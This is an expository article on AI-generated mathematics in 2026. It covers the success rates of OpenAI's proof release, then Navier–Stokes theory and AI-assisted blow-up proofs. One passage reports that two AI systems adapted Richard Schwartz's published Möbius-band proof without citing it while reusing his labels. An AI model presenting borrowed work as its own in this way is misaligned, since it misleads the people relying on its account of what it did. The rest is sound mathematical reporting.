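News reports give both 722 and 372 as the size of the release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) explains that OpenAI sorted the 722 papers into 372 groups. Because there are nearly two papers per group, dividing 722 by the 4,000 problems posed would count many problems more than once. A success rate should be calculated starting from 372, which is 9.3% of the problems posed.

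Not all 372 are solutions. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% and special cases for another 27%. The share of posed problems that the model fully solved is therefore

$$\frac{0.63 \times 372}{4000} \approx \frac{234}{4000} \approx 5.9\%.$$

About 100 more problems, or 2.5%, had a special case solved.

By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The rate would still be about 6% even if all three withdrawn proofs had been counted as full solutions, but four days was a short time to look for errors. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

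The run was surprisingly cheap. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each full solution cost about as much as 17 attempts, or $1,700 to $17,000. That range includes the $10,000 from *FrontierMath Erdős*, but both ends are guesses.

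A 6% success rate on 4,000 problems is still remarkable if the problems were hard, and some certainly were. Leech and colleagues mention a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a result far stronger than any before it. OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours. Leech and colleagues also note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Unless the way of counting changed, the success rate must depend heavily on the choice of problems.

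### Universal proofs and counterexamples

Some of the best-known AI results from earlier in 2026 were counterexamples. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry, and in July Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he said Claude Fable 5 had found. One might suspect that AI is good at searching for counterexamples but much worse at proving that a statement holds in every case.

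The October release is evidence against this. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples and describe most as general proofs, though some of these proofs cover only special cases. Even if all 78 counterexamples were among the 234 or so full solutions, about 156 of those solutions, or roughly two-thirds, would not be counterexamples.

Of the five conjectures that Astra solved in *FrontierMath Erdős*, it proved three and disproved two, but the disproofs show why this distinction is a poor measure of difficulty. One concerns sets whose subsets all have different sums. The powers of 2 have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller largest member than {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for every positive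 fraction, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ. No single set could have refuted the conjecture, so the disproof needed an argument covering every fraction.

The other disproof is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The chromatic number of a graph is the fewest colours needed to give joined points different colours. The conjecture was that for any function f that grows without bound, however slowly, there is a graph with infinite chromatic number in which any n points can be made two-colourable by deleting at most f(n) edges. Astra refuted it with a single function f, but most of the disproof is a proof of a universal statement, that three colours are enough for every graph that meets the condition for that f.

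### Why the rates do not form a trend

Here are the main results in order of date:

| Test | Month in 2026 | Who chose the problems | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős statements | May | Contributors to Formal Conjectures | 9 of 353 | 2.5% |
| OEIS conjectures | May | Gemini | 44 of 492 | 9% |
| First Proof, second batch | June | Research mathematicians | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| OEIS conjectures again | August | Gemini | 147 of 492 | 30% |
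| *FrontierMath Erdős* | September | Bloom | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release | October | OpenAI | About 234 of 4,000 | 6% |

These rates rose sharply in June and fell almost all the way back by September. The differences mostly reflect the problems, along with the budgets and the standards for accepting an answer, rather than changes in AI's mathematical ability.

Comparisons on a single list are more informative. The success rate on the same OEIS conjectures rose from 9% to 30% in three months, which is real progress whether it came from the models or the agents. The gap between the same models can still vary from list to list. In the OEIS sample, the newest models were only a few percentage points ahead of the previous generation, but on Bloom's list only the newest model solved anything. A small improvement in general ability may have been enough to make a few harder problems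 solvable.

An "open" problem may also have a published solution that nobody has noticed. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" in Bloom's catalogue means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found solutions in papers unknown to Bloom, who called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted the post.

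Counting solutions that were already in the literature can greatly change a success rate on open problems, as the results of Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia show. Aletheia worked through 700 Erdős problems that the catalogue listed as open. *LeanMarathon* reports that 13 of the 200 candidate solutions that received a grade (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". Those 13 are 1.9% of the 700 problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) says this isn't a proof-success rate because some of them were solutions found in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four open problems that Aletheia solved autonomously, which is 0.6% of the 700.

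A new proof may still follow earlier work very closely. Problem 2 in First Proof's second batch was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had solved after about four years of intermittent work. Three systems passed, all by adapting his published proof. Two of them didn't cite the proof, although they reused his labels.

Unreported failures can distort success rates more than any of this. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, it put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) observed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the ten successes came from ten attempts or, say, 4,000.

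The October release was better in this respect because OpenAI disclosed the figure of 4,000. But it published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Bloom and Adamczewski released their problems and the code for running the test, so others can repeat it with a new model and compare the results directly.

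## The Navier–Stokes problem and the partial results before 2026

Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about ninety years before OpenAI's system proved two of its four official statements in September 2026. Some of the many theorems they had proved about the equations sound very close to a solution. The theorems left specific gaps, and most of these come from one fact about how the equations behave at small scales.

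### The equations

At each position x and time t, a fluid has a velocity u(x, t), which is a vector, and a pressure p(x, t), which is a number. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives the official statement of the problem. In vector notation, the equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \operatorname{div} u = 0.$$

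The first equation is Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small piece of fluid:

- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u·∇)u is convection. A piece of fluid also changes velocity because it moves to places where the flow is different. This term contains u twice, which makes the equation nonlinear and hard.
- νΔu is viscosity. It pulls neighbouring pieces of fluid towards the same velocity, and the positive number ν measures its strength. Setting ν to 0 gives the Euler equations.
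- −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low pressure.
- f is an outside force, such as gravity.

The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed, so as much fluid flows into any region as flows out.

The problem specifies the initial velocity, written u°, and the force. Both must be smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order. In open space, they and all their derivatives must also shrink faster than any inverse power of the distance from the origin. A solution must be smooth at all times t ≥ 0, and its kinetic energy must stay below some fixed bound. In the periodic version, the flow repeats in every unit cube, like a flow in a box whose opposite faces are joined.

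### Four statements, one prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers its prize for a proof of any one of four statements:

- **(A)** In open space with no force, for every ν > 0 and every smooth start u°, there is a smooth solution for all time.
- **(B)** The same is true in a periodic box.
- **(C)** In open space, for every ν > 0, there are a smooth start u° and a smooth force f for which no smooth solution lasts for all time.
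- **(D)** The same is true in a periodic box.

Any viscosity can be turned into ν = 1 by rescaling time and speed, so the quantifier over ν does no work. Without it, the statements for open space are

- (A): ∀ u°, ∃ (u, p), (u, p) is a smooth solution with f = 0
- (C): ∃ u°, ∃ f, ∀ (u, p), (u, p) is not a smooth solution with force f

The negation of (A) is ∃ u°, ∀ (u, p), (u, p) is not a smooth solution with f = 0. This is stronger than (C), which lets the prover choose a force. An unforced blow-up would therefore refute (A) and prove (C) with f = 0, while a blow-up with a nonzero force would prove (C) but leave (A) undecided. At least one of (A) and (C) must be true, and both could be.

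Without a force, a fluid at rest stays at rest forever. In OpenAI's proof, a force drives such a fluid to blow-up, which proves (C) and (D) but does not by itself refute (A) or (B).

The original wording of the periodic statements left a loophole because it required the velocity to be periodic but not the pressure. Tao (2011) showed in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem* that changing to a moving frame of reference could then remove the effect of the force, so regularity without a force would imply regularity with one. Tao knew of no other result that derived forced regularity from unforced regularity. An erratum to Fefferman's statement now closes the loophole by requiring the pressure to be periodic too.

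### The energy bound

The most useful general fact about the equations is that the fluid cannot create energy. This follows from setting f = 0, taking the dot product of u with each term of the first equation, and integrating over all of space.

The time derivative gives the rate of change of the kinetic energy, ½∫|u|² dx. Convection gives nothing, because integration by parts turns it into a multiple of div u, which is 0:

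$$\int u\cdot(u\cdot\nabla)u\,dx = \int u\cdot\nabla\tfrac12|u|^2\,dx = -\int \tfrac12|u|^2\operatorname{div}u\,dx = 0.$$

The pressure term vanishes for the same reason. Viscosity gives −ν∫|∇u|² dx, which is never positive. Adding up the changes from time 0 to time T gives the energy identity:

$$\frac12\int|u(x,T)|^2dx + \nu\int_0^T\!\!\int|\nabla u|^2\,dx\,dt = \frac12\int|u^\circ(x)|^2dx.$$

Neither term on the left can be negative, so the kinetic energy never exceeds its starting value. An outside force can add energy, but the forces the problem allows decay quickly enough to keep the total bounded.

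In a 2014 post, Tao described this identity and its consequences as essentially the only known bound that holds for large flows over arbitrary times. The bound limits the average of |u|² but not its maximum, so a fluid could move extremely fast in a tiny region and still have very little energy.

### Ten times smaller, a hundred times quicker

Suppose u and p solve the unforced equations. For any λ > 0, so do

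$$u_\lambda(x,t) = \lambda\,u(\lambda x,\lambda^2t), \qquad p_\lambda(x,t) = \lambda^2p(\lambda x,\lambda^2t).$$

To check this, substitute them into the first equation. Every term gains the same factor, λ³, so the equation still balances. The table shows what happens to a flow when λ = 10:

| Quantity | Factor | With λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1/λ | One tenth |
| Speed | λ | Ten times |
| Duration | 1/λ² | One hundredth |
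| Kinetic energy, ½∫\|u\|² dx | 1/λ | One tenth |
| ∫\|u\|³ dx | 1 | Unchanged |

The energy falls because |u|² grows by a factor of 100 while the volume shrinks by a factor of 1,000.

Suppose a flow turned into a tenfold smaller copy of itself after one second, the copy did the same in a hundredth of a second, and so on. Infinitely many copies would take 1 + 1/100 + 1/10,000 + …, or about 1.01 seconds, and the speed would grow tenfold each time. The energy identity does not rule this out, because each copy would need only a tenth of the energy of the one before, and the other 90% could go to viscosity.

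Mathematicians call the energy supercritical because it controls the solution less and less at smaller scales. Quantities that stay the same when one zooms in, such as ∫|u|³ dx, are called critical. Every known condition that guarantees smoothness required a bound at least as strong as a critical one, but all the known bounds were at the level of the energy. The mathematician Grujić calls this a "scaling gap".

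### Short times, small flows and flat flows

Fefferman notes that (A) and (B) hold if the starting velocity is small enough. For any smooth starting velocity, a smooth solution exists for some length of time that depends on that velocity. If the solution cannot stay smooth past a certain time, the speed must grow without bound as that time approaches.

Flows in two dimensions stay smooth forever. Jean Leray proved this for flows in an unbounded plane in the 1930s, and Olga Ladyzhenskaya later developed the theory. Zooming is less of a threat to smoothness in two dimensions than in three, because shrinking a flow tenfold reduces areas by a factor of 100 and increases |u|² by the same factor, so the smaller copy has the same energy as the original.

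The vorticity, ω = curl u, which measures how fast and about which axis the fluid spins, gives a more physical explanation. In three dimensions it obeys

$$\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)\omega = \nu\Delta\omega + (\omega\cdot\nabla)u.$$

The last term represents vortex stretching. When the flow stretches a spinning tube of fluid, the tube gets thinner and spins faster. In a two-dimensional flow, the axis of spin points out of the plane and the velocity doesn't vary in that direction, so the term is zero and the maximum vorticity never increases. Fefferman warns that the two-dimensional theorem gives no hint about three dimensions, because the main difficulties are absent in two dimensions.

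### Leray's weak solutions

Leray tried to prove that every three-dimensional flow has a solution for all time, but succeeded only after weakening the definition of "solution" (*On the motion of a viscous liquid filling space*, 1934).

The usual equation contains second derivatives of u, which may not exist at a singularity. Leray multiplied the equation by a smooth test function, integrated over space and time, and used integration by parts to move the derivatives onto the test function. The resulting equation makes sense even when u lacks those second derivatives. A weak solution is a function u that satisfies this equation for every test function.

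To construct a weak solution, Leray first solved a slightly altered problem whose solutions stay smooth, then took a limit as the alteration shrank to zero. The limit exists for all time and satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations in the ordinary sense except at irregular times, which form a set of total length zero.

The theorem left open whether there are any irregular times. Leray suspected that there were, but wrote that he had "not succeeded in creating an example of such a singularity". He also couldn't prove that a starting velocity determines only one weak solution. According to *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, notes on a lecture by Javier Gómez-Serrano, Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo showed in 2022 that the same starting velocity can have more than one weak solution when a force acts on the fluid. Hou, Wang and Yang announced a computer-assisted proof in 2025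 that this is also true without a force.

These uniqueness results do not settle the prize problem, because when the initial data are smooth, Leray's solution agrees with the smooth solution for as long as the smooth one exists.

### How large a singularity can be

In 1982, Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg proved that singularities are very sparse in a suitable class of weak solutions. A point in space and time is singular if the speed is unbounded in every neighbourhood of it. They showed that one can cover the set of singular points with cylinders whose radii add up to as little as one likes. A cylinder with radius r in space lasts for a time r², which matches the scaling of the equations.

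This rules out a singularity that stays at one point for a whole second. Cylinders of radius 0.1 last 0.01 seconds each, so covering that second takes 100 of them, and their radii add up to 10. Larger cylinders give a smaller total, but it is never below 1. The same argument rules out a singular point that moves along a curve over time.

A singularity at one point and one instant is still possible, because an arbitrarily small cylinder can cover it. One such singularity would refute (A). The theorem restricts possible singularities to a very small set but doesn't decide whether any exist. Fefferman calls it the best theorem of its kind and says that going further looks very hard.

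### The L³ criterion

The critical quantity in the table is the L³ norm of a flow, the cube root of ∫|u|³ dx. In *L_{3,∞}-solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations and backward uniqueness*, Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverak (2003) proved that a solution stays smooth for as long as this norm stays bounded, so the norm must become arbitrarily large before any blow-up.

This rules out the sequence of exact copies imagined above. Every copy has the same L³ norm as the original, so the norm would stay bounded and, by the theorem, the solution could not blow up.

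The proof was difficult because a bounded L³ norm still allows a fixed amount of ∫|u|³ to concentrate in smaller and smaller regions. In an expository paper, Escauriaza and colleagues call this possible concentration the main obstacle. They ruled it out with a backward uniqueness theorem, which says roughly that a solution of a heat-like equation cannot vanish at a final time unless it was zero before.

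To get statement (A) from this theorem, someone would have to prove that the L³ norm always stays bounded. The energy identity does not give that. The 2003 proof also gave no rate at which the norm must grow. Tao (2019), in *Quantitative bounds for critically bounded solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations*, supplied one: if the blow-up happens at time T, then at some times arbitrarily close to T the norm exceeds a fixed power of

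$$\log\log\log\frac{1}{T-t}.$$

The triple logarithm grows so slowly that it is only about 1.7 with $10^{-100}$ units of time left, so a simulation could never confirm or exclude such growth.

### A lemma that would have been enough

Mathematicians did know what a sufficient lemma would look like. Measure the size of a flow by the H¹ norm, which combines its speeds with their rates of change in space. The lemma would say, for unforced flows in a periodic box:

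- ∃ F, for every smooth solution u and every time T while it lasts, size(u(T)) ≤ F(size(u°), T)

The order of the quantifiers is crucial, as in the estimates of Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens. A single function F must work for all flows, including ones that come very close to blowing up.

Tao (2007) proved that this bound is equivalent to statement (B). The lemma is therefore a useful target, but proving it is as hard as proving (B).

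### Tao's averaged equation

A common strategy was to combine the energy identity with general estimates for the other terms. Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, proved that this can't work. With ν = 1 and no force, one can write the Navier–Stokes equation as

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \Delta u + B(u,u),$$

where B(u, u) combines convection and pressure. The energy identity follows from the single fact that ∫B(u, u)·u dx = 0. The standard estimates say how large B(u, u) can be when one knows the size of u and its derivatives.

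Tao replaced B with an average, B̃, of many altered copies of it, made by rotating the flow, rescaling it by limited amounts, and adjusting the strengths of its different frequencies. Averaging preserves nearly all the usual upper bounds, perhaps with larger constants. Tao also chose the average so that ∫B̃(u, u)·u dx is still 0. The new equation therefore has the same energy identity and essentially the same estimates, but Tao constructed a smooth initial flow from which its solution blows up.

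If someone proved a lemma using only the energy identity and those estimates, then derived global regularity from the lemma using nothing else, the same proof would apply word for word to the averaged equation, which does blow up. The derivation must therefore contain an error, though the lemma may well be true and Lean could verify it. The averaged equation rules out every proof of this kind, which is a much stronger result than the observation that a method has failed so far.

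The result also gives a quick test for new proofs of global regularity. If a proof never uses a property of B that B̃ lacks, it is wrong. Scientific American reported at the time that supposed proofs appeared every few months, and that each had a fatal flaw.

Some arguments use structure that the averaged equation seems to lack. For example, the proof of the L³ criterion bounds the nonlinear term at each point using the vorticity and its first derivatives, and Tao saw no reason why the averaged equation should allow such a bound.

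### How the averaged flow outruns viscosity

Exact copies under the scaling u_λ lose most of their energy at each step. Tao's blow-up keeps nearly all of it.

If a tenfold smaller copy kept all the energy, its speed would be $10^{3/2}$, or about 32, times higher, and everything in it would happen $10^{5/2}$, or about 316, times faster. Viscosity acts only 100 times faster at a tenth of the size, so its relative effect shrinks at every step and becomes negligible. Tao's steps are much smaller than tenfold and lose a little energy, but the same comparison holds. The L³ norm also grows at each step, as the 2003 theorem would require of the real equation.

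Standard methods prove global regularity if the friction is stronger. Replacing −Δ with $(-\Delta)^{5/4}$ is enough, because friction then acts about 316 times faster on motions a tenth of the size.

It is hard to make all the energy reach one scale before any of it moves on to the next. Nets Katz and Nataša Pavlović had studied a simplified model with one number for the strength of the flow at each scale. In that model, each scale starts passing energy to the next smaller one before it has received all the energy from the larger one. The energy therefore spreads over many scales, and viscosity has time to remove it.

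Tao used four numbers per scale and connected them like an electrical circuit with three types of component. One pumps energy from one number to another, the second uses one number to set off exponential growth in another, and the third rotates energy between two numbers. The circuit holds the energy at one scale for a while, then abruptly passes almost all of it to the next. Tao compares the result to a machine that builds a smaller, faster copy of itself and erases the original.

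This blow-up is artificial, because the averaged equations keep only the interactions that promote it. But Tao suggested that similar components might be built out of a real fluid without viscosity and used to make the true equations blow up. The Euler equations conserve other quantities besides energy, which limits the possible designs. Fefferman told Scientific American that the proposal was "a tall order" but very interesting. On his blog, Tao said he was increasingly inclined to believe that the true equations blow up, though only for a very small set of starting flows.

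### From a simulation to a proof

The other approach was to look for a blow-up by computer. In 1993, Robert Kerr found apparent signs of blow-up in two vortex tubes spinning in opposite directions, but Hou and Li later found none at much higher resolution, as *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* recounts.

Much of this work concerned the Euler equations, because they contain the same convection and pressure terms as the Navier–Stokes equations. The survey *Blow-up or no blow-up?* suggests that the balance among those terms may matter even more than viscosity.

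In 2014, Guo Luo and Thomas Hou simulated an Euler flow in a cylinder and found strong evidence of a singularity at the wall. Chen and Hou (2022), in *Stable nearly self-similar blowup of the 2D Boussinesq and 3D Euler equations*, turned this scenario into a theorem: some smooth flows with finite energy in a cylinder blow up in finite time. Near the wall, the problem closely resembles the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid whose density varies, so most of the proof concerns those. It goes roughly like this:

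1. Zoom in on the singularity at the same rate as the flow concentrates, so that a blow-up looks like a flow settling near a fixed profile.
2. Construct an approximate profile by computer and bound its residual, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equations.
3. Prove that small disturbances die away. The main part of this uses inequalities proved by hand. A smaller part requires computer solutions of auxiliary equations, with rigorous limits on their errors.
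4. Reduce the whole argument to a list of inequalities between constants, and check those by computer.

The second part of the work, Chen and Hou (2023), carries out the finite set of checks. The analysis in the first part shows that the checked inequalities are enough for the theorem to cover every disturbance below a certain size. After zooming, the true solution stays close to the approximate profile right up to the blow-up. *Analytic finite-rank corrections for singularly weighted estimates* (2026) describes linking the numerical profile to a strong enough theory of stability as the fundamental difficulty in such proofs.

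A mathematician named Zhang challenged the proof's numerical accuracy. He recomputed the vorticity at one grid point from the published velocity data, and his value differed from the published vorticity by about $10^{-5}$. He thought the paper guaranteed an accuracy of $10^{-7}$. In *A clarification on the distinction between nonlocal error and profile residual error*, Chen and Hou (2026) reply that he had measured the error in recovering velocity from vorticity, whereas the proof needs a bound on the residual. The velocity error contributes to the residual only after being multiplied by other factors. At this grid point, which is more than $10^{13}$ units from the origin, those factors are around $3\times10^{-5}$ or smaller. The figure of $10^{-7}$ came from a remark about how hard the construction was, and was never a certified bound.

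Their reply also makes clear that the proof neither establishes nor needs an exact profile near the approximate one.

In the Caltech notice *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations*, Peltz (2022) called the theorem "a huge leap forward" for the Navier–Stokes problem. That description was generous, because the theorem is about a fluid without viscosity and requires a wall, which none of the four official statements of the problem allows.

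Viscosity would also overwhelm this particular blow-up. With time T − t remaining, viscosity smooths out differences over a distance of about $\sqrt{\nu(T-t)}$, while the singular region in the Chen–Hou blow-up shrinks roughly like $(T-t)^{2.92}$. With ν = 1 and 0.01 units of time left, viscosity acts over a distance of 0.1, but the region is only about a millionth of a unit across. A blow-up of this form can survive viscosity only if the exponent is below ½. (In Tao's averaged equation it is about 2/5.)

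### Neural-network searches for unstable singularities

The Chen–Hou singularity is stable under small disturbances that preserve the flow's symmetry. A slightly different starting flow still blows up, so an ordinary simulation could find the singularity. The unstable singularities that mathematicians expect in fluids without walls are harder to find, because rounding errors alone would make a simulation that runs forward in time miss them.

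In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for the profiles directly with neural networks, as Ganeshram and colleagues later did for the Euler equations. The training also had to find the number λ (unrelated to the λ in the table above). The singular region shrinks like $(T-t)^{1+\lambda}$, and only certain values of λ allow a smooth profile.

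They searched three systems:

| Equations | Singular profiles found | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| CCF, a one-dimensional model | 1 stable, 2 unstable | $10^{-13}$ for the best two, $10^{-7}$ for the third |
| Flow through a porous material | 1 stable, 3 unstable | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| Boussinesq with a boundary | 1 stable, 3 unstable | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

For each system, they also checked how small disturbances to a profile behave. The first unstable profile had one direction in which disturbances grow, the second had two, and so on. This pattern is good evidence that the profiles are real and that the search did not skip any between them.

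They are still unproven candidates. A residual of $10^{-13}$ is close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues say it meets the requirements for a computer-assisted proof. For an unstable profile, such a proof also requires initial conditions so precise that no growing disturbance appears.

The hope for Navier–Stokes was that more unstable singularities would shrink more slowly and so survive viscosity. The CCF model gives some support, since its second unstable profile should survive dissipation of the form $(-\Delta)^{\alpha/2}$ for α up to about 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the first. Ordinary viscosity has α = 2, far above both values.

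The Boussinesq profiles are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to their values of λ:

$$\lambda_n \approx 1 + \frac{1}{1.4187n + 1.0863}$$

for the nth unstable profile. As n grows, λ approaches 1, so the exponent 1 + λ falls from about 2.9 towards 2. It would have to fall below ½ to beat viscosity. If the formula holds, no singularity in this family would carry over to the Navier–Stokes equations, however unstable it was. Wang and colleagues present flows with walls as an intermediate step, and a family in open space could follow a different rule, but in 2025 they had not found one.

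## The 2026 proofs that fluid equations can blow up

In 2025, researchers used neural networks to search for fluids that blow up without an outside force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been working on a less fashionable approach, in which an outside force drives the fluid towards a singularity. They proved their theorems without computers and tried to make the force as smooth as they could. Statement (C) of the Navier–Stokes problem allows a force only if it is perfectly smooth, so the rougher their forces were, the further they were from proving it. In September 2026, two groups working with AI announced, twelve hours apart, that they had proved blow-up with smooth forces, first for the Euler equations and then for the Navier–Stokes equations.

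Finding a forced flow that blows up is easy. One can take any incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite, substitute it into the equation, and define the force f as whatever is left over, so that the equation holds. But f normally becomes infinite when the speed does. The hard part is finding a flow in which the infinite terms cancel and leave a smooth force.

### A cascade of smaller and smaller waves

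Martínez-Zoroa began developing the method in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. He calls it an "infinite cascade", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A blog post by Tao (2026), *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains a single step. Let N(u) stand for all the terms that involve the flow, so that the equation is N(u) = f. Start with a smooth flow $u_{\text{lo}}$ and its smooth force $f_{\text{lo}}$, and add a pattern of much finer waves, $u_{\text{hi}}$:

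$$N(u_{\text{lo}}+u_{\text{hi}}) = f_{\text{lo}}+f_{\text{hi}}.$$

If the waves almost solve the equation on top of the existing flow, the extra force $f_{\text{hi}}$ is tiny. The waves can still become strong because the existing flow stretches and shears them, making them grow exponentially. They start out negligible and dominate the flow shortly before the blow-up. The combined flow then serves as $u_{\text{lo}}$ for an even finer set of waves. Repeating this step produces a sequence of smooth flows whose limit is not smooth.

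The total force is a sum of infinitely many small contributions and is smooth only if they shrink fast enough. Suppose the waves at stage n have frequency $k_n = 10^n$ and require an extra force of size $\varepsilon_n$. The derivative of sin(kx) is k cos(kx), so each derivative multiplies the size of the stage-n contribution by $k_n$.

If $\varepsilon_n = k_n^{-3/2}$, the contributions to the first derivative of the force shrink like $10^{-n/2}$ and have a finite sum. The contributions to the second derivative grow like $10^{n/2}$, so the force has one derivative but not two. If instead $\varepsilon_n = k_n^{-n}$, the contributions to the tenth derivative rise to $10^{25}$ at stage 5 but fall to $10^{-200}$ by stage 20. The contributions to derivatives of every order eventually shrink in the same way, so this force is smooth.

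Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's theorem for the three-dimensional Euler equations was close to the first case. According to OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation*, the force in that theorem has a first derivative that can differ between two nearby points by roughly the square root of the distance between them. For the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, Córdoba (2025) and two co-authors obtained a rougher force, whose first derivative varies like the distance to the power 0.155. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did better with the equation for a fluid seeping through a porous material, where they made each stage's approximation more accurate than the last, as in the second case, and kept every spatial derivative of the force bounded.

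### The first smooth forces

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, set out to complete this programme using AI models from several companies. Progress was slow for most of a year. Then, in August 2026, a model produced a proof for the Euler equations that Buckmaster called "the most horrendous I have ever read". Lean accepted a version of it on August 22.

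Just before midnight on September 7, the pair released three results, all with smooth forces and Lean proofs. The first, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM blow-up to uniformly space-time smooth forcing*, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, concerns the porous-medium equation and makes the force smooth in time as well as in space. The fluid's density stays finite, but its gradient becomes infinite, so neighbouring bits of fluid have sharply different densities.

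The second result is similar. *Blowup for the Boussinesq equations with smooth forcing*, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, starts with a fluid at rest and a smooth temperature pattern. The temperature stays bounded while its gradient and the vorticity become arbitrarily large. The third result is blow-up for the three-dimensional Euler equations with forcing.

They had planned to spend longer turning the machine's proofs into readable papers, but OpenAI had heard about their progress. Buckmaster called one of the papers "AI slop" and apologised for its state.

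These theorems did not account for viscosity. Viscosity damps waves a hundred times faster when they are ten times finer, so the larger flow has to amplify them faster than viscosity damps them. Alpöge and Buckmaster thought they could already handle an easier version of the Navier–Stokes equations, but Lean had not finished checking that proof. Tao judged that their method had a good chance of extending to the full equations. He also thought a forced blow-up looked feasible in the near future, and OpenAI announced one the next morning.

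### Putting the whole cascade into the starting flow

OpenAI's agents had first proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no force. The starting velocity in their theorem is smooth, unlike the rough one in Elgindi's result, and is zero outside a bounded region. There is also no wall, whereas Chen and Hou's result is for fluid in a cylinder.

A force can introduce each new set of waves when the construction needs it. Without a force, the starting flow must contain all the infinitely many sets, and their sum must be smooth. Each set must also stay negligible until the construction needs it.

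In this theorem, the gradient of the velocity becomes infinite, which is enough to end smoothness even if the speed stays bounded. A fine wave can have a steep slope without much speed. For example, the wave (1/k) sin(kx) never exceeds 1/k, but its slope reaches 1 however large k is.

Each stage of OpenAI's construction goes roughly like this:

1. Take an exact smooth solution of the Euler equations, called the parent, with a strong shear near the origin.
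2. Add a small packet of finer waves. Choose its shape so that it is minuscule at time zero but grows quickly once the parent's shear starts to act on it.
3. Correct the packet until the sum is again an exact solution, called the child. (A forced construction could leave a small error for the force to absorb.)
4. Show that the packet has become a stronger shear by a certain target time, and that it points in suitable directions to amplify the next packet.

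The child then becomes the parent. The target times approach a finite time T, and the velocity gradients at those times grow without bound.

This is a proof by induction, and as with the sums of odd numbers, the induction hypothesis has to contain more than the final theorem. For example, the agents carried an upper bound on the second derivatives of the pressure from each stage to the next. This bound is not part of the theorem, but step 2 uses it to show that a suitable packet exists.

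The starting flows of the successive stages converge to a single smooth starting flow. If its solution stayed smooth past T, its gradients would have an upper limit, and it would have to stay close to the later children up to their target times. But the children's gradients at those times have no upper limit, so the solution cannot stay smooth past T, which completes the proof.

### A vortex that shrinks and stretches

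In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's cascade, the waves build the singularity, whereas in OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a large vortex produces it and the waves keep the necessary force smooth.

The theorem states that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed at time t = 1 while its kinetic energy stays bounded. This gives (C), because two smooth solutions with bounded energy, the same start and the same force must agree for as long as both exist. Any such solution that lasted for all time would have to match OpenAI's flow up to t = 1, where the speed is unbounded, so none exists. Repeating the flow in every cell of a periodic box gives (D).

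The core of the vortex is a narrow column at its centre. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and leaves along it, flowing upwards above a dividing layer and downwards below it. The fluid spins faster as it moves inward, like a skater pulling in her arms. Viscosity carries some of the spin back out, and the inflow has to replace it.

The core's dimensions depend on the remaining time τ = 1 − t and a fixed number h between 0 and 0.01. The last column of this table takes h = 0.005 as an illustration:

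| Quantity in the core | Proportional to | When τ falls by a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | $\tau^{1/2}$ | 100 times smaller |
| Height | $\tau^{1/2-h}$ | 95 times smaller |
| Speed around and along the axis | $\tau^{-1/2-h}$ | 105 times larger |
| Kinetic energy | $\tau^{1/2-3h}$ | 87 times smaller |
| ∫\|u\|³ dx | $\tau^{-4h}$ | 1.2 times larger |

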